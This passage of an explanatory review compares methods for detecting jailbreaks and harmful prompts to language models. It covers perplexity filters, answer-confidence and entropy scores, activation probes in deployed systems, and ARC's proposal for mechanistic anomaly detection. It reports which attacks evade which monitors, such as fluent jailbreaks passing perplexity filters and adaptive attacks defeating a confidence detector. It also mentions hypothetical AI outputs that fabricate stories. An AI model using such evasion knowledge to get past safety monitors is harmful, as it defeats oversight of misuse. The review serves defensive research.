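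GPT-2's perplexity is a generic surprise score, but the complete filter is partly specialized because its classifier learned from labeled attacks which combinations of perplexity and length to flag. Alon and Kamfonas used labels even to find the best value for the simple threshold, 997.

### Scoring a prompt in pieces

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters. The first scored the whole prompt at once. The second split the prompt into windows of 10 tokens, to keep ordinary text from diluting the high perplexity of a garbled passage, and flagged the prompt if any window's perplexity exceeded a threshold.

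They set both thresholds without using any jailbreaks, based on a collection of harmful requests written in ordinary language. The plain filter's threshold was the highest perplexity of any prompt in the collection, and the windowed filter's was the highest perplexity of any window. The filters therefore flagged none of these requests, which was consistent with their purpose of detecting garbled text rather than harmful intent.

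Both filters caught at least 99% of the garbled attacks on each of five models. When Jain and colleagues tested attacks adapted to perplexity filters, the windowed filter still caught about 80% of them, while the plain filter caught almost none. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* looks for improbable text at a finer scale, one token at a time.

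Both filters had high false positive rates. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model supplied the probabilities. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack and the windowed filter caught every attack, only about one alarm in 90 would be real. Jain and colleagues consider the false positive rates too high for a filter that blocks prompts, but suggest it could select prompts for further checks.

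These measurements conflict with a common argument for perplexity filters. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the filters appealing because legitimate prompts are rarely improbable, which keeps the false positive rate low.

### Fluent prompts in a 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six jailbreak defenses, including a perplexity filter. It tested 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter used 10-token windows and five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 combinations of prompt, model and threshold, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

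The 3,000 records contain only 100 distinct texts. A prompt filter receives the same text whichever model will answer it, so using six models adds little information about the filter. Using five thresholds also adds little, because a text that scores below the lowest threshold is also below the other four. If the 100 prompts were a random sample of fluent jailbreaks, zero detections would show with 95% confidence that the filter catches fewer than about 3% of such jailbreaks. With 3,000 independent prompts, the limit would be 0.1%.

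The number of successful jailbreaks also reflects the models more than the filter. About 260 of the 346 successes came from one model, IBM's Granite 4.1, and two models had none. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without a defense and 11% in the filter's records. The filter blocked nothing, so the difference must come from something else, such as variation between runs.

The selection of prompts made a poor result for the filter likely. Pratap and colleagues wanted to test attacks that violate the filter's assumptions, so they defined their category as fluent prompts with perplexity in the range of ordinary text. They also concluded that the attacks score below the average benign prompt and that no threshold could catch them without flagging most benign traffic. But they did not run the filter on benign prompts or publish the perplexity values, so their results do not establish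 this.

Pratap and colleagues tested a simpler detector than Alon and Kamfonas's classifier, but that classifier would probably have done no better, since it missed all 23 fluent prompts in its own test. Alon and Kamfonas had already reported in 2023 that their method misses fluent prompts, and Pratap and colleagues present their result as confirming this limit. Their audit is useful because it tests the limit on newer models and a separate collection of prompts.

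Other tests show that how well perplexity filters work depends on the attack. In Saghir's experiments, perplexity detected jailbreaks much better than chance. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests on Google's Gemini 2.0, three kinds of attack succeeded 65% to 99.8% of the time despite a perplexity filter, but at most 0.4% of the time with the best classifier tested.

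### Confidence in the first token of the answer

A fluent jailbreak may look ordinary and still have an unusual effect on the model. Several groups therefore measure the model's answer or its internal layers instead of the prompt.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, measure how confident the model is in the first token of its answer. Their explanation is that a jailbreak brings the model's safety training into conflict with the request, or falls outside what that training covered, so the model spreads its probability over more ways to begin. Let $z_v$ be the raw score that the model gives to candidate token $v$. The confidence is the highest probability of any candidate:

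$$P_{1,\tau} = \max_v \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The detector flags a prompt if this confidence is low. A *temperature* $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities. If $\tau = 1$ and the model always writes its most probable token, the negative logarithm of the confidence is the surprisal of the answer's first token.

Changing the temperature can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. Suppose one prompt gives three candidates raw scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, confidence is 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, it is 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses.

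Chen and colleagues also put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant," before each prompt. They found that this raised confidence more for benign prompts than for jailbreaks. They tested the method on six models from the Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco families, with equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts. The benign prompts came from collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language tasks. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

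| Jailbreak prompts | Prompt perplexity | Confidence without the instruction | Confidence with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.49–0.69 | 0.43–0.92 | 0.79–0.97 |
| Fluent, machine-written | 0.70–0.82 | 0.05–0.89 | 0.75–0.96 |
| Based on one fixed template | 0.01–0.03 | 0.30–0.98 | 0.82–0.99 |

With the instruction, confidence clearly beat perplexity on the hand-written prompts. In the last row, perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because the template-based prompts were much more predictable than the benign ones. An operator could catch the template-based prompts by flagging low perplexity, but that rule would miss garbled attacks.

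Confidence had the same problem without the added instruction. On one Vicuna model, its AUROC for fluent, machine-written jailbreaks was 0.05, so the model was nearly always more confident when it began to answer a jailbreak than a benign prompt. The proposed explanation therefore does not hold for every model, and an operator who relied on low confidence alone would have to check each model first.

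The method uses some labeled data, because Chen and colleagues chose the temperature by measuring detection performance on training examples. But a test with another Vicuna model suggests that this choice contributed little. For fluent, machine-written jailbreaks, the AUROC was 0.162 without either adjustment, 0.171 with the temperature alone, 0.786 with the instruction alone and 0.796 with both. Chen and colleagues wrote the instruction by hand, so most of this improvement did not require training on attacks. A second version of the method learns the instruction from labeled jailbreaks and benign prompts. It raised the AUROC on the same test to 0.997, but this training makes it a specialized detector.

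First-token confidence does not replace perplexity for garbled prompts, which perplexity still detected better. An attack designed with full knowledge of the detector and the model reduced the detector's AUROC on one Vicuna model to 0.476, slightly below chance. The benign test prompts did not specifically include harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so these experiments cannot show how often the detector would flag them. Such requests might also make a model less confident about how to begin its response.

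### Surprise in the first ten tokens

Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, use the first ten tokens of the answer instead of one. They expect a model to be fairly certain when it answers a benign prompt, and when it refuses a harmful one with a standard phrase. A successful jailbreak should lead it into less familiar wording. Their score is a weighted average of the surprisals of the answer's tokens:

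$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} r_i \left[-\ln p(x_i \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right]$$

The weight $r_i$ measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes when token $i$ is removed, and the weights add up to 1. A surprising noun therefore usually gets more weight than a surprising "the". Rubenbauer and colleagues call the score predictive entropy, although it uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, not those of all candidate tokens.

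The threshold is the score that a quarter of 50 benign prompts exceed, so setting it requires no example attacks. An answer that contains a phrase such as "I cannot" is treated as a refusal, which needs no alarm.

In the main test, each model received 50 benign prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. The table gives $F_1$ scores, which weight precision and recall equally. Llama Guard 3 1B is a small guard model.

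| Model that answered | Weighted surprisal | Unweighted surprisal | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Weighted surprisal did well on three of these models but was the worst method on Vicuna. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since a model that readily answers harmful requests would not become uncertain when given one. If they are right, weighted surprisal fails on the models where detection is most needed. The comparison is also unfair to Llama Guard, which was given only the first ten tokens of each answer and, as Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge, needs considerably more text.

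They did not compare their score with the perplexity of the prompt. A perplexity filter might also have caught the jailbreaks, because almost all of them placed different requests inside the same text, and for most models that text contained many garbled strings. The results are also weak evidence about other jailbreaks, since 50 requests inside the same text are close to a single attack repeated 50 times.

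The threshold causes a larger problem because it flags a quarter of the benign prompts by design. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about one alarm in 250 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack. The false alarm rate could be higher on other data. For Llama 3 8B, the threshold set from the 50 benign prompts was 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues then scored prompts from a larger collection, counting as benign those that the model did not refuse. The middle half of these had an average score of 0.24, so the detector would probably have flagged about half of them or more. Some of them may have been harmful, though, because the collection contains harmful requests that the model may not have refused.

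### Changes in entropy inside the model

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) looks for a signal while the model is still reading the prompt. It uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate layer's activations to turn them into scores for the next token. This gives a probability for every candidate token, and hence an entropy, at each layer and position in the prompt.

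They then ask whether the entropy tends to rise or fall as the prompt goes on. If it is 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits at four successive positions, its average is 3.5 bits and it falls at every step. If it is 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, the average is the same but it rises at every step. Their most successful score on two of three models, *monotonicity*, is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts:

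$$\text{monotonicity} = \frac{\text{number of steps in the harmful direction}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

Nikolenko and colleagues used labeled examples of each model's behavior to estimate the harmful direction, which was downward for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but upward for Gemma 7B. They reported results from a layer about 69% of the way through each model because that position performed best on average. The detector needs no training in the usual sense, but it is partly specialized because labels determined both the layer and the direction it uses. Researchers who build trained probes make similar choices.

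The harmful test prompts came from three collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Most are plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks that disguise them, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the models complied. The experiment therefore tests whether entropy can identify harmful requests. The researchers paired each collection with two sets of ordinary benign prompts. In a separate test, they used benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The table gives mean AUROC values. The last column is for a simpler score, the average entropy at the last layer tested.

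| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary benign prompts | Monotonicity, borderline benign prompts | Average entropy, ordinary benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 | 0.919 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 | 0.638 |

On borderline prompts, monotonicity was worse than chance for all three models, so harmless requests tended to look more harmful than harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues accept that the score responds to how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. They regard ordinary requests as more typical of real use. But a filter would be most useful when harmless and harmful prompts are hard to tell apart, and this score would mislead the operator in those cases.

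The last column weakens another of their conclusions, that average entropy carries little information compared with its trend. For Llama and Qwen, average entropy at the last layer tested did almost as well as monotonicity at the selected layer. Average entropy is closely related to perplexity, because entropy is expected surprisal, so a plain perplexity score might also have done almost as well. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons against perplexity, length and topic to future work.

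Prompt length could strongly affect these results. On Llama, the maximum first-layer entropy across the prompt had an AUROC of 0.930. Longer prompts have more chances to produce a high maximum, so a length difference between the harmful and benign collections could produce this result even if the model processed both in the same way. Matching the prompts for length, as Saghir did, would show how much of the signal remains.

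## Probes trained to recognize harmful requests

Probes depend on labels much more heavily than the method of Nikolenko and colleagues, which used them only to choose a layer and a direction. To build a probe, researchers run a model on many exchanges labeled harmful or harmless, then fit a small classifier that separates the two groups by their activations. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no additional computation. Since then, researchers at Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI have built probes for use in commercial services.

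### From token scores to an alarm

A linear probe gives each token a score. If $a_t$ is the list of the model's activations at token $t$, the score is

$$z_t = w^{\top}a_t + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training. The formula $1/(1+e^{-z_t})$ turns the score into an estimated probability of harm, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means about 95%.

The operator needs one decision about the whole exchange. Averaging all the scores would dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, as it does in a perplexity filter, while taking the highest score would let one spurious token trigger a false alarm. A common compromise is to average the scores over short windows of tokens and use the highest average.

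Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, average over 16 tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

Once the probe is in use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight replaces the window, because it requires storing only one number. The probe can raise an alarm while the model is still writing its answer.

Training such a probe is awkward because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless question, and only one may go on to something dangerous. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead minimize a weighted sum,

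$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \omega_t\left[-\log p_t\right], \qquad \omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_r e^{\bar z_r}}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label at token $t$. If the smoothed scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −4, −2 and 3, the last point gets about 99% of the weight, so low scores for the harmless opening cost almost nothing. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on the highest score, where a false alarm is most likely.

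### Accuracy and cost

The training data were synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, generated from written rules about what counts as harmful. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's larger models, rated how harmful each exchange was. The probe learned to predict these ratings from the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Using more than a quarter of the data did not improve the probe.

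Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from a model about a third its size. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The test used about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, all by testers whose attempts were not used in training. The probe let through fewer harmful answers than the smaller classifier and almost as few as the larger one, with an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Smoothing and weighting each helped, and using both worked best.

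The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A threshold set on ordinary chats is therefore little help in predicting how often a chemistry student would trigger an alarm.

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. A perplexity filter that runs GPT-2 small needs about 250 million, roughly 660 times as many as the probe. A surprise score can still add almost no computation if it uses probabilities that the monitored model has already computed, but low computation is no longer an advantage unique to surprise scores.

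In practice, running a probe slows the model slightly. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured a 4.8% drop in output speed with 64 users when a somewhat more complex probe shared the model's processors. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the drop to 0.6%.

### The probe in Anthropic's full system

Anthropic's system runs the probe on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the final score is

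$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe adds information that a second language model would not.

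In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The probe can raise many false alarms at this first stage because they use only some extra computation. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a fine-tuned language model on every exchange.

Anthropic also offered testers up to $35,000 to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. One method got answers to more than five, a rate of 0.005 such discoveries per thousand attempts. The rate for the company's previous generation of classifiers, which used about 28 times as much computation, was 0.019.

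One discovery is too few to show that the new system is more robust. The 95% interval for its discovery rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts, which includes the older system's rate. The human testing also measured the whole system, so it cannot show how well the probe would have done alone.

### Hidden states and perplexity on the same attacks

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) tested an activation-based detector and a GPT-2 perplexity filter on the same inputs. The attacks were jailbreaks and *prompt injections* (attempts to override an application's instructions), and both kinds came as text and as images.

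SALLIE stores the activations of about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious training inputs, recorded at the last token of each input. For a new input, it finds the $k$ most similar stored examples at each layer in a chosen range $L$, and averages the share that are malicious:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L}\frac{\text{malicious examples among the } k \text{ nearest at layer } l}{k}$$

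If four of the five nearest examples are malicious at one layer and three of five at another, the score is 0.7. This is a nearest-neighbor detector like those in the tests on unfamiliar text, except that it has labeled examples of both malicious and benign requests.

Azov and colleagues set the thresholds for both methods to catch as many validation attacks as possible while flagging at most 0.1% of harmless validation inputs. The table gives the results on text. GPT-4.1-Mini, a general language model from OpenAI, received a description of the attacks but no training examples.

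| Detector | Jailbreaks missed | Prompt injections missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 99% | 67% | 33% |
| SALLIE, using Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SALLIE, using Gemma 3 | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 7% | 1% | 0% |

On text alone, SALLIE with Phi-3.5 had an $F_1$ of 0.79 and the perplexity filter had 0.31. The filter flagged a larger share of harmless texts than of attacks. Over text and images together, the scores were 0.87 and 0.21, but that comparison is less fair because the filter could not read the images.

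The test was hard for perplexity for two reasons. First, the text jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, so most were plain harmful requests in ordinary wording. Second, nearly all the harmless validation texts were exam questions, while the harmless test texts included hotel reviews and general instructions. A threshold that flagged at most 0.1% of the harmless validation texts flagged 33% of the harmless test texts. SALLIE had the same problem to a lesser degree. The version using Gemma 3 flagged 6% of harmless texts.

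SALLIE's performance on attacks from new sources depended heavily on the model whose activations it used. Its training data excluded two collections of prompt injections in images, VPI-Bench and Astra. With Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught every attack in both, but it also flagged 11% of harmless images. With Gemma 3, it caught 99% of VPI-Bench but none of the 140 attacks from Astra. The training data contained other injections in images, so these results concern new sources of a familiar kind of attack. Azov and colleagues leave to future work a systematic test that withholds one source at a time.

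*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) suggests why labels help. It compares the activations of eight models on benign prompts and on jailbreaks written as instructions. Average activation size was broadly similar for the two groups, especially in Llama and Mistral models, and the differences were confined to particular layers and positions. The paper describes a jailbreak's effect as "subtle, structured changes" to otherwise normal processing. A small classifier trained on 20 summary numbers per prompt still separated the groups well.

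A trained classifier can detect a change that a general distance mostly misses. Suppose activations vary independently in 1,000 directions, and jailbreaks shift them by two standard deviations in one direction. A probe that has learned this direction separates jailbreaks from normal prompts with an AUROC of 0.92. The Mahalanobis distance adds the shift to the random variation in the other 999 directions, so its AUROC is only about 0.53. Kadali and Papalexakis's result fits this explanation but does not prove it, because they did not test such a distance and similar average sizes do not rule out a large change of direction.

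### Long inputs and long conversations

Anthropic's comparison of the probe with separate classifiers used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks on inputs of up to about a million tokens. Most of these probes were trained only on short inputs and conversations. In the table, the harmless conversations are discussions of cybersecurity that never become malicious, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general language model prompted to do the task.

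| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
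| Attention probe, highest 10-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Averaging scores across all tokens missed nearly every long attack because the harmless tokens diluted the high scores. Taking the highest running average fixed this but produced many false alarms, since a high score is likely to appear somewhere in a million tokens. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but its weights can still spread too thinly over a long input. Limiting the weighted average to windows of ten tokens solved most of the problem without any long training examples. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

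No probe in the table handled multi-turn conversations well. The windowed probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it flagged fewer harmless conversations. The false alarm rates are imprecise because, judging by the percentages, they come from a set of only about 61 conversations.

Alfano and colleagues gave their probe a memory that updates at each token, so its scores can depend on earlier messages. They trained it on about a million labeled segments of sessions in which AI agents used tools, sometimes for cyberattacks. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful segments. Kimi K3, a large language model given the written policy, caught 72.7%. Both became less accurate as the preceding context grew, but the probe remained more accurate than Kimi K3. Only 29 sessions had more than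 128,000 tokens of preceding context, so the comparison is weak at that length.

Most of the probe's advantage was in locating the harm. When the task was only to identify sessions that contained harm, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also had an advantage because a more elaborate procedure using language models had labeled both its training segments and the test segments. The probe had learned from that procedure's labels, while Kimi K3 was given only the policy.

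### Harms outside the training data

The main objection to probes is that their builders must supply examples of each harm. A probe trained on exchanges about weapons can't be expected to give a high score to financial fraud or to an agent that obeys a planted instruction. Alfano and colleagues accept that extending their probe from cyberattacks to biological weapons would require new training data, a new policy and new tests.

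The objection is weaker when the harm is familiar and only its disguise is new. A jailbreak changes how a request looks, but a successful one still leads to the harmful content that the probe has learned to detect. Kramár and colleagues tested this with known jailbreak techniques that were absent from training. The linear probe with a plain average missed 70.5%, while the windowed probe missed 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. Good results on one set of new disguises may not carry over to another, however. On a set of jailbreaks that the researchers generated for the test, the windowed probe missed 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%.

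A probe also performs worse in new settings, even within the subject it was trained on. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on long agent sessions and tested it on isolated cybersecurity requests. At false positive rates below 10%, the three general language models they tested did slightly better than the probe. The probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, while none of the language models flagged more than 0.09%.

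One response is to broaden the training data. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving up to about a million labeled segments, with no clear plateau. Anthropic's linear probe stopped improving much earlier, perhaps because it is simpler or because its data were less varied. Synthetic data may also be too easy. At a stricter threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92% of synthetic harmful sessions but only 73% of those from actual deployments.

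Builders can also retrain a probe when a new harm appears. Alfano and colleagues' probe has only about 350,000 parameters, and retraining it leaves the monitored model unchanged. Collecting and labeling training examples is harder. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends adding a description of the monitoring task to the model's input before probing. This method needs fewer examples and generalizes well, but it takes more computation for each input.

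Another option is to send doubtful cases to a general language model, which can apply a written description of a harm without labeled examples of it. Kramár and colleagues sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of inputs on which the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower estimated error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large.

New languages pose a different problem because they may express a familiar harm in unfamiliar wording. Surprise scores can fail badly here. Feng and colleagues' combination flagged nearly all harmless chats in Swahili. A probe could do better if the model represents the same request similarly in different languages. Azov and colleagues discuss OMNIGUARD, a 2025 detector that looks for representations shared across languages and trains small classifiers on them. Such a classifier might recognize a familiar harm in a new language, but somebody still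 has to notice a new kind of harm first and then describe it or collect examples.

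## ARC's proposal to detect outputs produced for unusual reasons

In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, proposed a detector that would not need a description or examples of a new harm. It would work out why a model produces its normal outputs, then flag any output the model produced for a different reason. Nobody has built this detector, but the proposal describes a kind of misbehavior that ordinary surprise scores cannot detect.

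### The diamond in the vault

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a story. An owner keeps a diamond in a vault full of cameras and has an AI model that accurately predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond either because it will still be there or because a thief will take it and tamper with the cameras. "ELK" stands for *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to reveal which of these reasons is behind its prediction.

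The surprisal of the predicted picture does not distinguish the two cases, because the picture is the same in both. It is unsurprising because the cameras have shown the diamond all along. The surprise score would rise if a thief left the vault looking empty, but not if the cameras still showed the diamond.

ARC states the problem in terms of a function $f$, which combines the model with some property of its output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. $D$ is a set of normal inputs and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average of $f$ over them. For a new input $x^*$, the deviation from normal is

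$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

Whether the output is normal depends on how much of this deviation comes from the reasons that explain why $f$ varies on $D$. Suppose the owner sometimes takes the diamond out, so $f$ averages 0.6 on $D$, and $f(x^*) = 1$. The output is normal if the presence of the diamond accounts for the whole difference of 0.4, and a mechanistic anomaly if it accounts for none of it. An anomalous output could be normal for another choice of $f$ or $D$. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which applies the idea to backdoored models, similarly defines normal mechanisms relative to a trusted set.

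*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives a small example. A circuit takes three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It outputs 1 if $b$ is at least as large as both of the others, which is the usual reason, or if $a = c$. The inputs (2, 9, 4) and (7, 3, 7) both produce a 1, but for different reasons. If each number is equally likely to take any of 1,000 values, every input has the same surprisal of about 29.9 bits. The outputs are also identical, so surprisal cannot distinguish the two cases. Checking whether the usual reason applies does distinguish them, because $b$ is the largest number in the first input but not in the second.

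### Unusual inputs and unusual processes

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Xu compared the proposal to factory quality control, which can discard any widget whose measurements are several standard deviations from the average. ARC wants to apply a similar test to the reasoning behind an output. A model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any it has received before, but if it uses the same method as before, the detector should not flag the output.

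The table extends another example from the interview, in which an AI journalist covers a coup. The table's surprise score is computed from the events the journalist is asked to cover.

| | Ordinary process: the AI reports what its cameras show | Odd process: the AI makes the story up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input: a council meeting | Normal output. Surprise is low and there is no alarm. | Mechanistic anomaly. Surprise is low, so the score misses it. |
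| Odd input: a coup that collapses within a day | Normal output. Surprise is high, so the score raises a false alarm. | Mechanistic anomaly. Surprise is high, but no higher than for an honest report. |

The score reflects how rare the reported event is, not whether the story was invented. It would flag the invented story about the coup, but only because coups are rare. A surprise score for the finished article could help if invented stories were oddly worded, but a fluent model could avoid odd wording.

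ARC also lists cases in which a language model might produce the same words for different reasons. If a model is asked whether at least one of two statements is true, it may answer "yes" because it treats the first as true or because it treats the second as true. A character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the information to answer correctly, or because it predicts that the character would lie.

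### What counts as an explanation

Researchers need an exact definition of a reason to build such a detector. ARC looks for explanations that derive a behavior from the network's weights and the properties of its inputs. "Training rewarded it" is not such an explanation, because two models could earn the same reward in different ways.

Formal proofs are the strictest kind of explanation, but ARC considers them unworkable for large networks. A proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of the network, even if it is irrelevant to the behavior being explained. ARC instead proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume that parts are unrelated until somebody points out a connection. Their conclusions are best guesses that further evidence can overturn.

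Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before calculating any of them, a sensible guess is that each digit averages 4.5, so the sum is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to

$$5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$$

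and leaves the guesses about the other digits alone. Learning that the second digit is 4 brings the estimate back to 90. Once all 20 digits are in, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. ARC would like an algorithm that does this for any mathematical quantity, including the behavior of a neural network, but no such general algorithm exists yet.

Given an explanation, ARC would detect anomalies by checking which parts of it a new input depends on. Suppose the diamond appears safe on camera for three reasons in the normal data. In 95% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 4.95% a guard stops the thief, and in 0.05% somebody has tampered with the cameras unnoticed. The operator does not know which reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones make up less than 0.1% of cases. The detector considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the normal cases, and raises an alarm if any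 of these sets fails to explain the new input. Tampering triggers an alarm because a set can leave it out and still cover 99.95% of cases. A foiled theft doesn't trigger one, since every set must include the guard to reach 99.9%.

The method fails when normal behavior has many rare causes. In ARC's example, the diamond appears safe for a billion equally common reasons, and the operator tolerates bad reasons at most one time in a billion. The detector can then leave out any single reason, so it cannot distinguish a harmless one from tampering.

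### Surprise accounting

Because almost any behavior can be explained by piling up enough special assumptions, ARC also needs a way to judge explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures their quality in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the details of the explanation that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second is the surprisal of the behavior for someone who accepts the explanation. A good explanation makes the total small.

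ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of inputs. To someone with no explanation for this, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

The circuit has two halves that read the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate that outputs TRUE if either half does. Specifying that the gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 outputs now has a surprisal of only $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.415 bits.

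The NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern, which takes 15 bits to describe, one for each pair of corresponding positions. The pattern makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. The resulting reduction in surprise barely offsets the 15 bits.

The last pattern is that every AND gate in the top half corresponds to an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds another 7 bits, one for each of the seven pairs. Together, the patterns make the bottom half the negation of the top half, so one half is always TRUE and the output has zero surprise.

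| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates also match | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| All gates match | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

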